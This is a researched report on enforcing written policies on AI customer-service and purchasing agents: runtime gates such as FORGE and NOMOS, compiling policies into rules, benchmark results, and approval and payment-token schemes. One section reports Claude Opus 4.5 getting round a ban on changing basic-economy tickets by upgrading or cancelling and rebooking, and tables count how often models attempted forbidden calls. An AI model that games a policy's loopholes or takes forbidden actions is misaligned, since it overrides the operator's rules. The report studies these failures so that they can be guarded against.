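They also built a harder test, which showed that a gate can help a lot but can also fail. A user gives the assistant a procurement plan with, say, ten steps, then asks for the steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished ones again. The assistant must do each step exactly once, and a single mistake in a 44-turn conversation counts as failure. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-235B passed 38% of the conversations when it had only the transcript. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, an instruction on every turn to 84%, and a gate to 98%.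 When the model reasoned before each reply, the gap was much smaller, with 80% for the transcript alone and 95% for the gate.

In this test, the gate depended on a language model to work out which step the user meant. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword all the requests, the accuracy of that matching fell from 100% to about 97.7%, or roughly one misread request per conversation. That was enough to cut the success rate with the gate from 100% to 78%. The transcript and the checklist alone did no worse than before.

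A gate can even make an assistant perform worse. In PM-Bench, another test that Zhang and colleagues tried, the assistant has to notice when something it planned to do has become due, which takes judgement about ordinary text. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with no help and 55% when a gate enforced a model's judgement about what was due. The gate blocked about 22 choices in each run, 17 of which were correct. A gate that enforces airline rules could fail in the same way when those rules depend on a traveller's reason for cancelling.

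### Do better models need the rules less?

The newest models don't stand out on the airline test. GPT-5.1, which is about a year old, led OpenRouter's table of 3 December 2026 with 80.0%. Much newer models are level with it or just behind. An earlier version of the table, copied in *tau2 bench airline*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2% and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7%. Twenty-eight entries in the December table fall between 76% and 80%, and a single model's results often vary by two or three points from run to run.

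The test itself is probably holding the scores down, because it would be surprising if a year of progress had made models no better at changing a flight. OpenRouter's data service labels the tasks as the "verified" set, which suggests faulty answer keys are no longer the main problem. But the grading program looks for exact strings, so it fails an assistant that reports a saving of "$23,552.50" when the expected string is "23553". The simulated customer, an older Gemini model, sometimes ends the conversation before the assistant has finished. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host models, and thinks there is still room for better scores.

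Studies that tested assistants both with and without rules show the trend better. The table combines the airline results from Palumbo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers, ordered by the score without rules. Each study counted forbidden calls differently, so the last column allows only a rough comparison.

| Model | Without enforced rules | With enforced rules | Change in points | How often the model tried something forbidden |
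|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 48% | +12 | 52% of tasks, one attempt each |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 54% | +15 | 24% of attempts |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 77.5% | +14.5 | 38% of tasks, over four attempts |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 70% | +2 | 20% of tasks, one attempt each |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 73% | 75.5% | +2.5 | 3.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86% | +7.5 | 24% of tasks, over four attempts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81% | −1.5 | 4% of tasks, over four attempts |

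The gain tends to shrink as the starting score rises. The three weakest performers gained 12 to 15 points, while the other four gained at most 7.5. A model's age doesn't predict its gain well. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and gained far more, although the two studies used different simulated customers and rules. The gain seems to depend mainly on how often a model attempts something forbidden, and capable models still differ a lot in how often they do. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar scores without FORGE, yet FORGE intervened in twelve of Claude's tasks and only two of Gemini's.

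None of these studies tested a gate with the strongest models of late 2026, so how much one would help them is unknown. The gain on these airline tasks is likely to be small, because a model that already passes about 80% of them has few failures left, and some of those come from the grading or the simulated customer.

Rules could still be useful even if they raised the success rate only slightly. The test counts a wrong total and a forbidden refund as the same failure, but an airline may be able to correct the total with an apology, while the refund costs it money. With Qwen3.6-35B, for example, the gate did not measurably improve the success rate, but forbidden changes fell from seven in 200 attempts to none.

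## How is a written policy turned into rules a machine can enforce?

Someone had to turn the airline's written policy into rules before any of these gates could block a call. An engineer can do this by hand, but the work is slow and part of it has to be redone whenever the policy changes. A language model can draft rules much faster. Palumbo and colleagues used one to translate policies into Datalog for FORGE, then reviewed the result. Bad rules are dangerous because a gate enforces them as strictly as good ones.

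*NOMOS*, a paper from October 2026, measures how often this happens. NOMOS is a compiler, here a program that translates a policy from ordinary English into rules that a gate can apply. Corners, the company that built it, has published the rules NOMOS produced but not the program.

### From a sentence to a rule

The test airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". NOMOS first uses ordinary software, without a language model, to split the policy into separate clauses and note which section each came from.

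A language model then turns each clause into candidate rules. For each rule, it has to pick a condition from a fixed list and name the tools the rule should guard. For this sentence, it picked the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. The list has 34 conditions across the airline, shop and telecoms tests. People wrote all of them, along with the code that checks whether each one is true. The translation is therefore only partly automatic, because people decided in advance which facts the rules can depend on.

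The model must write each rule as "block when" followed by a condition. In an earlier version it could phrase rules freely, and some came out backwards, blocking the case the policy allowed. Its output also varies from run to run, so NOMOS repeats this step five times and keeps only the rules that a majority of runs produced.

Next, ordinary software checks every candidate. For the basic economy rule, it confirms that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists, and that the tool takes a reservation number, which the gate needs to look up the cabin. It also checks for other rules that contradict this one. Finally, NOMOS writes out a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` while the reservation's cabin is basic economy, and attaches the original sentence to it.

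When a traveller asks to move a Friday flight, the gate compares the proposed tool call with the facts it has recorded, which come only from tool results and the traveller's messages. The gate ignores any claim by the model that the traveller has agreed to something.

NOMOS has two types of rule. A FORBIDDEN rule, such as the basic economy rule, blocks a call while its condition is true. A PRECONDITION rule, such as the rule that the traveller must say yes before any change, blocks a call until its condition is true.

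As with Apollo-1's requirements and prohibitions, a missing fact blocks the call under a PRECONDITION but not under a FORBIDDEN rule. For example, if the model tries to change a reservation that it never looked up, the gate has no record of the cabin and can't establish that the ticket is basic economy, so it lets the call through. For this reason, NOMOS prefers preconditions for confirmation and authorisation, but it doesn't protect the ticket class check this way because none of its ten airline rules requires the assistant to look up the reservation first. When Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, ran the assistant, the only two violations that got past the gate were failures to look up the reservation.

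### Rules that block the wrong thing

The shop's policy requires the assistant to authenticate customers at the start of the conversation by finding their account from an email address, or from a name and postcode. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that find the account. No customer could have been authenticated, so every tool would have stayed blocked. Four of the 53 candidate rules for the shop had this defect. NOMOS repairs it by using a table of which tools can make each condition true and exempting those tools from the rule.

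A similar mistake affected the airline's confirmation rule. The policy requires a yes before the assistant updates the booking database, but some candidates also required one for eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so the assistant would have had to ask permission to check a flight's status. NOMOS limits confirmation rules to tools that change something.

Other candidate rules could never have worked. Some tied the insurance condition to the tool for changing flights, which does not take the information the condition needs. Others depended on authentication, but the airline has no authentication tool. A much stronger language model made the same kind of mistake when the researchers had it draft the airline's rules. One of its rules would have permanently blocked all 14 of the airline's tools, but the gate discarded that rule on loading.

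The model produced 79 airline candidates in its five runs, and ten became rules.

| What happened to the candidate | Number |
|---|---|
| Rejected because it guarded "all tools" and could not be narrowed | 11 |
| Rejected because the tool does not take the information the condition needs | 8 |
| Rejected because no airline tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 |
| Rejected because too few of the five runs produced it | 3 |
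| Merged with a duplicate | 42 |
| Became a rule | 10 |

More than half of the 79 candidates were duplicates, which accounts for most of the fall to ten. The number of candidates with a structural defect is more informative. There were 29 (37%), made up of the 24 in the first three rows and five confirmation candidates that NOMOS repaired and passed on to the vote. In a separate trial with all the checks turned off, NOMOS produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five shop rules, three of which could not function.

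These checks are easy to run, but they can't show whether a rule makes sense. They also examine each rule separately, so two rules will both pass even if each blocks the tool the other needs.

The telecoms policy tells the assistant to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the assistant should send one. The rule was well formed and passed every check. To find such errors, NOMOS replays its rules over recorded conversations in which an assistant worked without a gate, and counts how many tool calls each rule would have blocked in the conversations that ended successfully. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded the tool for restoring a phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 tool calls. The right repair was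 therefore to remove the payment-request tool from the rule rather than delete the rule.

NOMOS flags a rule for repair if it would refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. This catches a rule that is completely backwards but can miss one that is only partly wrong, such as the basic economy rule. The policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights, but the rule blocks every use of `update_reservation_flights` for these passengers, even though the tool handles cabin changes as well as flight changes. In the successful conversations, all 15 of the rule's refusals were of attempts to change only the cabin. At least four of those changes were clearly allowed, while the others raised further questions about price or payment. The researchers also wrote 16 airline rules by hand as a reference, and their version of this rule contained the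 same mistake.

### What the rules did for the airline

The researchers tested the ten rules on the 50 airline tasks, with five attempts at each. Google's Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, wrote the rules and acted as both assistant and customer. They then repeated the test with Llama in both roles, using the same rules. They counted violations with the 16 handwritten rules to avoid grading the gate by its own.

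| | Gemma, no gate | Gemma, gate | Llama, no gate | Llama, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change something | 353 | 116 | 413 | 28 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 359 (86.9%) | 2 (7.1%) |
| Calls that broke no rule | 119 | 113 | 54 | 26 |
| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% | 14.0% | 44.0% |

With Gemma, the share of calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, but the assistant also made only a third as many changes. The gate seems to have removed the bad changes and left most of the good ones, since the number of calls that broke no rule fell only from 119 to 113. That count matters because an assistant can also avoid violations by doing nothing.

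Llama's acceptable changes, by contrast, fell by half. With the gate, it passed 117 of 250 attempts but made only 28 changes, so it must have changed nothing in at least 89 of the attempts it passed. About half of the airline tasks call for no change, so an assistant that gives up can still score well. The doubling of Llama's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it became more useful to travellers.

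Gemma's 8.4-point gain on a single attempt could be due to chance. Its gains in pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4 were statistically significant, so the gate made it more consistent. On the shop tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of the calls that change something, and the success rate did not change significantly.

The starting figure of 66.3% depends on a strict reading of the confirmation rule, under which every change needs its own yes. If a traveller approves a list of three changes at once, the second and third count as violations. If one yes can cover a whole list, the figure is 36.8% without the gate and still 2.6% with it. The strict reading can also block a change the traveller has approved. In one conversation, a traveller approved a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the model's second attempt because the first had used up the traveller's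 yes. The model could have asked again, but it apologised and transferred the traveller to a human agent.

The 2.6% also covers only the clauses that somebody wrote down as rules. NOMOS found candidate rules in six of the policy's eight sections. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full policy and a sample of 160 calls from the airline and shop tests, it objected to 14 calls under clauses that the handwritten rules did not cover, such as a ban on changing a trip's destination. But Claude was an unreliable judge of these calls. For example, it rejected some cancellations as too late when the traveller had booked only 23 hours earlier.

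Gemma is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are only weak evidence of how much NOMOS would help those models. For writing the rules, though, a small model may be enough. Gemma's ten rules gave a pass^1 of 47.6%, compared with 46.4% for rules drafted by the stronger model and 42.8% for the handwritten ones. Only the gap between Gemma's rules and the handwritten ones was statistically significant. A company could therefore compile its policy on its own computers without sending it to anyone.

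A language model could instead read the policy before each change, which avoids compiling it into rules. In tests with a stronger model as the checker, the assistant succeeded about as often as with the gate, but conversations took 74% longer. When a small local model did the checking, the assistant passed all five attempts on only 16% of the tasks, half as many as with the gate.

### How much of a policy can become rules?

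Ten rules is not many for a policy of this length. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, the Carnegie Mellon researchers who ran the previous section's experiment with enforced airline rules also went through the airline's policy sentence by sentence to see how much of it could be enforced in principle. Of 120 sentences, 69 only gave information or were otherwise out of scope. The researchers judged that ordinary software could enforce 42 of the other 51. They repeated the analysis for two more assistants.

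| Assistant | Requirements | Enforceable by software | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. For example, software can check that a reservation belongs to the customer who asked to cancel it. It can also show a fixed confirmation screen beforehand, or a fixed summary afterwards, so the language model doesn't have to write either one. Only five requirements, all medical, needed software that tracks the order of events or where information has gone.

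The 74% is the researchers' own judgement, though they wrote working checks for most of the requirements they counted as enforceable. A language model generated the medical policy because there were so few real ones to study. Of the 80 tests of AI agent safety and security that the researchers reviewed, 49 gave the agent no safety rules. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", but didn't define the word. Only seven contained rules that anyone could verify.

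No consistent policy could have produced the correct responses in some of the tests. In one for sales software, the assistant was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer was "qualified", but to answer an almost identical question. The 74% therefore applies to policies written with some care. A company whose policy consists mostly of phrases like "use good judgement" should expect a much lower figure.

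The requirements that were hard to turn into enforceable rules were mainly of four kinds. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral, and some prohibited the assistant from making things up. Some set the order of a conversation, such as collecting a traveller's details before asking about the trip, and others required common sense.

### "Unless the user explicitly asks"

One rule that needs common sense is the airline's ban on offering compensation unless the traveller explicitly asks for it. Software can easily enforce part of the compensation policy by looking up whether the traveller has insurance, a business class ticket or the right membership status. But suppose a traveller writes, "I missed my sister's wedding because of you. What are you going to do about it?" Some airline staff would take this as a request for compensation and others would not.

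The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest that a company could replace such a rule with a cruder one that blocks the voucher tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that perfectly, but a customer who writes "I'd like a voucher, please" would get nothing. The rule also controls only the tool, so the model could still offer a voucher in its message. Whether the crude rule is better depends on whether the airline loses more by giving out unnecessary vouchers or by annoying customers who deserve one.

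NOMOS does not solve this problem. Only one of its ten rules covers the voucher tool, and that rule requires the traveller to say yes, but travellers seldom refuse a voucher. In the trial with the checks turned off, the model did draft a rule about who qualifies for compensation, but it applied the rule to every tool, and the checks normally reject rules that do this.

Another approach leaves the judgement to a language model but makes it as narrow as possible. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles a policy into a program that asks a small model short questions with fixed sets of answers, then combines the answers with ordinary code. For a rule about compensation, the program might ask the model about each message, "Does the customer ask for money, a voucher or other compensation?" The code would then check whether the model answered yes for a message before the assistant's first offer.

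They did not test this rule, but one of their tasks is similar. A customer service assistant should hand a conversation to a human once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, however it is worded. The program has to decide whether the assistant did this correctly. The small model GPT-5.4 nano was right 56% of the time with the whole policy in its instructions, and 82% of the time when it answered the narrow questions instead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91% running programs developed for GPT-5.4 nano, about the same as the 89% that the much more expensive GPT-5.5 reached by reasoning over the whole policy.

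SCOPE uses a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write the questions and the code. The same model then invents conversations that the program is likely to get wrong, labels them according to the policy, and revises the program. This improved accuracy on three of the four tasks but made no difference on the fourth, handing over to a human. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the finished program can only be as correct as the strong model's interpretation of the policy.

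An accuracy of 91% falls far short of the guarantee that a gate gives for a rule about dates, but narrow questions do make the judgements more consistent. On a task about identifying items on a screen, Mazza and Levi ran each system five times. DeepSeek and another open model changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of the examples when they used the program, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 working from the full policy. If an airline's assistant wrongly refuses a voucher, staff can also see which question got the wrong answer and reword that question.

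In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), a language model extracts facts from the customer's question, such as the weight of each bag, and never sees the policy. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then applies the rules. On 300 questions about the total cost of a flight with baggage, three models got between 94% and 100% right with this method, and a small fourth model got 61%. When the policy was put in their instructions instead, none of the four got more than 38%. The gap may be smaller for the strongest current models, which were not among the four.

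The solver's advantage disappeared when the rules called for judgement. Nair and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if workplace situations complied with a personnel policy, which included a ban on working under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Models scored between 93% and 97% with the solver and 95% or 96% without it. Once a model has decided that somebody was drunk at work, applying the ban requires no further reasoning. A solver would probably not help with the compensation rule either, since nearly all of the difficulty lies in deciding whether the traveller asked.

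Even the baggage rules were less complete than they seemed. For 94 of the 300 questions, the solver found two or three different answers that all satisfied the rules, because the policy did not specify which bag was free when a passenger's bags had different weights. The researchers set the solver to choose the cheapest answer. That is sensible, but it is a pricing decision that an airline might want to make itself.

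### Following the letter and missing the purpose

A rule can match the written policy exactly and still fail to do what the company wanted. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets basic economy passengers pay to move to a higher cabin, and it lets passengers in higher cabins change their flights. An assistant can therefore upgrade the ticket, change the flight and then move the traveller back down, and the policy entitles the traveller to a refund of the difference in price.

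In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 found its own ways around a rule that basic economy tickets could not be changed. According to Anthropic's report on the model's tests, Claude reasoned that upgrading a customer's ticket would make the change possible "within policy". It sometimes also cancelled a booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this was not a modification. It seemed to do so out of sympathy. When one simulated customer had to travel at a different time after a death in the family, Claude's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking".

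The correct answer in the benchmark was a refusal, so these attempts were scored as failures. Claude scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a version corrected by Anthropic, although the corrections also addressed other faults. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

Anthropic judges the upgrade differently in two documents. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls it "insightful (and legitimate)" and presents it as the kind of creative problem-solving that customers value, but adds that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as gaming the rules. The test report is more critical, and describes the result as something "the policy was designed to prevent". Both views are defensible, because the policy gives no reason why basic economy tickets can't be changed. The upgrade fits the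 rule's purpose if the airline wants people to pay for flexibility, but defeats it if the airline sells these tickets cheaply because it can count on the seats being filled.

Other models also had mixed results. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on gaps like this one, and two of the seven involved the upgrade. Three models attempted each task four times. Together, they passed one of the upgrade tasks in one of 12 attempts and the other in six of 12. GPT-5, the strongest of the three on the tasks without gaps, had the largest drop, passing 64.5% of attempts at those tasks but only 32% at the seven with gaps.

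A newer version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. The upgrade is now the right answer in one task and the wrong answer in the other, depending on the simulated customer's instructions. Cao, who works for the travel technology company Amadeus, argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks.

The shop's policy also has gaps, but they did no harm because the shop's software closes them. Once a customer has modified an order, its status changes and the software rejects further modifications, regardless of how the assistant interprets the policy. But the airline's software leaves a reservation open to further changes, so an assistant can take several permitted steps in a row.

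An ordinary gate would not stop the upgrade trick, because it checks the ticket at the time of the call, when the ticket is no longer basic economy. NOMOS's rule stops the trick, but only because it wrongly refuses every upgrade from basic economy. An airline that wanted to keep these tickets fixed could record each traveller's original fare and block flight changes if that fare was basic economy. An airline willing to sell flexibility could allow the upgrade and the flight change, and block only the later downgrade.

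Anthropic found that Claude stopped using the loophole once the policy made clear that it ruled out every way of changing a flight, including indirect ones. A language model can follow that instruction without a list of those ways, but a gate needs a particular fact to test, such as the original fare. Somebody at the airline therefore has to think of the loophole before they can add a check for it.

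## What should a person approve before an assistant pays?

Before a personal assistant buys a plane ticket, the traveller should approve the flight, the price, the card and the account. "Buy me a ticket" leaves all four open. The airline's rules determine which tickets it will sell or change, but not whether the traveller wants a particular flight enough to pay 320 dollars for it, so the assistant also needs the traveller's permission.

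### From access to cancellation

Suppose a traveller in Boston asks a personal assistant to buy a ticket to San Francisco for Saturday. The assistant may need access to the traveller's airline account, which can hold saved cards, passport details, other bookings and frequent-flyer miles. Sharing the password lets the assistant do everything in the account that the traveller can. According to Bot Mutiny's *United Airlines Bans Personal AI Agents From Booking Flights* (2026), United warned that sharing credentials "can expose sensitive information", and that assistants might make unintended purchases, change accounts or use up miles.

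It is safer for the airline to issue the assistant its own key, as many websites do for outside software. The airline can restrict the key to certain actions, and the traveller can withdraw it without changing the password. An assistant that is only comparing fares may not need the account, so the traveller can wait to grant access until there is something to buy.

The assistant also needs a defined range of actions. A password lets it cancel tickets as well as buy them, even when it only needs to buy one. If the key covers only searching and booking, the airline's system will reject a cancellation whatever the language model produces. A restriction that appears only in the model's instructions is another case of what Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. The traveller may not be free to delegate every step. United argues that using an assistant to check in could violate federal rules,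 including one that requires travellers to verify in person that their luggage contains no banned substances.

A spending limit of 400 dollars per purchase caps the cost of one mistaken purchase but would still allow five purchases of 390 dollars, so the traveller also needs to limit the total or the number of purchases. The limit should include extras, since a 320-dollar fare with a 45-dollar bag and a 40-dollar seat comes to 405 dollars. The assistant could still spend 30,000 miles or cancel a non-refundable ticket without charging the card, and only the restrictions on its actions can prevent those losses.

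The traveller has to approve an exact item and price, because a spending limit shows only how much they can afford to lose, not what they want to buy. For a flight, that means the route, date, times, passengers, ticket conditions, total price and card. Software should copy these details from the airline's offer. If the language model summarises them instead, it may leave out that the ticket can't be changed, and the traveller will have agreed to terms the airline isn't offering. Apollo-1 avoids this by reading back the recorded details before it acts.

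The assistant then needs a way to pay. An assistant that has an ordinary card number can spend money almost anywhere, and so can anyone who steals the number. A payment token is a substitute number that the card network links to the real card. The network can restrict where and how the token works, and can cancel it without replacing the card.

After the purchase, the traveller needs a receipt that shows both what they approved and what the airline charged. The airline's confirmation email covers only the charge. If the traveller says they asked for the 9 a.m. flight and the ticket is for 6 a.m., the email can't show whether the assistant made the mistake or the traveller approved the wrong flight.

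Finally, the traveller needs to be able to withdraw permission and to cancel a purchase. Withdrawing permission stops future payments but doesn't cancel a ticket the airline has already issued. The withdrawal has to take effect in the system that approves payments, because a switch in the assistant's app may come too late to stop a purchase already under way. If the traveller withdraws all access after a mistake, the assistant can't cancel the ticket, so it may be better to block new spending first.

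### A yes that stops being valid

A valid approval specifies the exact transaction. It expires after a set time, or sooner if the price or another important fact changes, and it covers only one attempt.

FORGE's airline rules fall short because they don't tie a traveller's approval to a particular reservation. An expiry time on the approval matters even if the fare stays the same, because the traveller's plans may change. Someone who approves a ticket on Monday and hears nothing may have bought one elsewhere by Wednesday.

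Limiting an approval to one attempt prevents an assistant from buying the same ticket twice, but a failed attempt can also use up the approval. In the NOMOS tests, a formatting error did this before a traveller's booking had gone through. It would be better to count a repeated request as part of the same attempt if the purchase is unchanged and both requests carry the same unique key.

In the Boston example, suppose the fare rises by 40 dollars between approval and payment.

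| Time | What happens | Is there a valid approval? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The assistant finds a nonstop Saturday flight for 320 dollars in total | No |
| 10:02 | The traveller approves that flight, ticket type, price and card until 10:17 | Yes, for 320 dollars |
| 10:06 | The assistant starts to pay, and the airline returns a new total of 360 dollars | No, because the price has changed |
| 10:06 | The payment software finds the mismatch and stops | No |
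| 10:09 | The traveller sees the new price, with the 40-dollar increase marked, and says yes | Yes, for 360 dollars |
| 10:10 | The airline charges 360 dollars and issues the ticket | No, because the purchase has used it |

If the traveller had also set a 400-dollar spending limit, the new fare would be within it, and software that checked only the limit would pay the extra 40 dollars without asking. The traveller could avoid being asked again by approving this flight at any price up to 370 dollars, but the assistant shouldn't infer that approval from a general limit.

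A lower price isn't always safe to accept. If the fare falls from 320 to 280 dollars because the airline now offers only a basic economy ticket, the traveller would lose the right to change the flight. Software could accept a price drop automatically if every other detail stays the same.

The software also has to compare the approval with the amount and booking it is about to submit. If it relies on the price the assistant found at 10:00, it will miss the increase. It has to check the booking as well as the amount, because a 6 a.m. flight may also cost 320 dollars.

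### The live ticket purchase

On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced a ticket purchase made through an assistant. Booked AI's assistant used Travelport's TripServices platform to get live offers from a major airline, FinWave Japan reports. The user reviewed the flight and fare in a chat, then approved the specific booking and amount.

Mastercard's Agent Pay let the assistant start the payment with a token. The card details stayed in a vault run by Basis Theory, and the assistant never received the card number. Another Mastercard system, Verifiable Intent, links the user's approval to the transaction so that software can compare them. If they don't match, the payment doesn't go ahead, and any later purchase needs a new approval from the cardholder. In the Boston example, the $360 charge would fail because the traveller had approved $320.

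After the payment was authorised, Travelport and the airline's systems completed the booking and issued the ticket. An assistant could therefore have an authorised payment but no ticket, for instance if another traveller took the last seat in between. A commercial service would need to cancel the authorisation automatically in that case.

The airline remained the seller, with no intermediate checkout. This fits a principle Mills quotes from Nambi Palanivelu of Cognizant, that AI can make recommendations but "the system of record has to commit". The airline's database determines whether the passenger has a seat, whatever the assistant tells them.

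The purchase shows that the four companies' systems can work together on a real ticket. It was a demonstration, and the companies have not named the airline, the flight, the price or a date for a commercial service. One successful purchase gives little evidence about the safety check. A better test would change the price or the flight after approval, repeatedly and in different ways, and count how many payments went through.

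Even a perfect check would only confirm that the purchase matched what the user approved. If the assistant offered a flight for the wrong Saturday and the user approved it, the purchase would pass the check.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet the next day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the real card details and requires a security check for every purchase. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped build it. The wallet is available at first through dots, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) describes as OpenAI's "always-on AI agents".

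Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes a wallet to which the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, they review the items, the total and the selected card, then approve with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This creates a record of what they authorised the agent to buy. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and charges the purchase to the real card.

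The order of these steps protects the user. The agent has no token until the user approves, so a misunderstanding or a planted instruction can't by itself make the wallet pay. This works only if the wallet is the agent's only way to pay. If the user also leaves the agent logged in to an airline account with a saved card, the agent can pay without the wallet. FORGE has the same weakness when a tool can reach the reservation system without passing through the gate.

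If the price changes after approval, the result depends on how tightly the network restricts the token. Newsroom America does not mention whether each token is limited to the approved total or to one shop. If it is limited to the approved total, a 40-dollar increase would make the payment fail. Otherwise, the user depends on the agent or OpenAI's software to detect the increase and request approval again.

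Because the token looks like an ordinary card, businesses can accept it through their existing checkouts, but their fraud filters may still reject it. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that shops have tuned their defences to stop automated purchases and now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI advises shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, and is working with fraud-prevention companies. For a traveller, a mistaken rejection can be expensive, because the fare may rise before the assistant can try again. If the airline accepts the payment but cancels the booking later, the traveller may not find out until the other flights are full.

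OpenAI says users keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. The record of approval could help a user if a shop charged them for the wrong thing, but hurt them if they approved the wrong thing by mistake. Who bears the loss is a separate legal question.

Bot Mutiny found no independent test of the wallet's security on launch day, so the evidence so far is OpenAI's own description. The wallet is available only to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible US card.

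### Permission for one purchase or for many

Both systems require approval for each purchase, so neither can buy a ticket while its user is asleep. OpenAI plans to change this. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, purchase category or time period. Users would approve these purchases in advance, with extra safeguards.

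In July 2026 eDreams ODIGEO, an online travel company, announced that it was working with Visa to let agents start transactions within limits the user sets. eDreams uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise verified agents. Verification helps the company tell a known agent from an impostor, but it doesn't show that the agent has interpreted the user's limits correctly.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, sets shared formats for both kinds of permission. It records them in mandates, which are digital documents with cryptographic signatures that reveal any later alteration. In the original version, if the user is present, the shop signs a cart with the exact items and price, and then the user signs it. This handles the fare increase differently from the Mastercard check, because an airline that signs an offer at 320 dollars commits to that price until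 the offer expires.

If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It describes the purchase in ordinary language and can include conditions that software can check, such as which sellers are allowed, whether the purchase must be refundable, and when the mandate expires. The agent can then buy something that fits the mandate without asking again. For example, a traveller might ask for a refundable Saturday flight to San Francisco for no more than 400 dollars, with the permission lasting until Thursday night.

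An assistant with standing permission therefore handles the 40-dollar increase very differently from one with approval for a single purchase. The table compares four permissions a traveller might give for the Boston flight.

| Permission | The fare rises from 320 to 360 dollars | The price stays at 320 dollars, but the only seat left is at 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| This flight at exactly 320 dollars | Software stops the payment | Software stops the payment |
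| This flight at up to 370 dollars | Software allows it | Software stops the payment |
| Any Saturday flight up to 400 dollars | Software allows it | Software allows it |
| Any Saturday flight after 8 a.m. up to 400 dollars | Software allows it | Software stops the payment |

A traveller who gives standing permission has to predict what could go wrong. They might remember to exclude early departures but forget to exclude a journey with two stops and a night in an airport. The agent may be able to work out from the ordinary-language description that such a trip is unsuitable, but payment software can enforce only conditions written in a form it can check. Companies face much the same problem when they turn written policies into rules. A signature shows what the traveller agreed to, but they may still have overlooked something when they signed.

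The permission should also end once the agent has bought the ticket. Otherwise, it might find a better flight an hour later and buy that too, with both purchases inside the limit.

Standing permission makes most sense when the traveller can undo the purchase cheaply. The test airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so an assistant could buy a ticket overnight and let the traveller review it in the morning. US rules give travellers a similar protection on many tickets booked directly with an airline at least a week before departure. The traveller has much more reason to approve the exact purchase when the ticket is non-refundable and the flight is the next day.

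### Do people read what they approve?

Approving every purchase protects people only if they notice what is wrong. Research on other kinds of prompts gives some reason to doubt that they will. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the list of permissions the app would receive. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

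Repetition seems to make this worse. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. An approval screen could also look different when something important has changed, for example by prominently showing a 40-dollar increase instead of only replacing the old total with the new one.

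People do heed some prompts, however. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, examined more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. People continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's security certificate, but about a third of Firefox's. For malware and phishing warnings, the figure was a quarter or less in both browsers. The design of a prompt and the danger it describes may strongly affect whether people heed it, although the two browsers also had different users.

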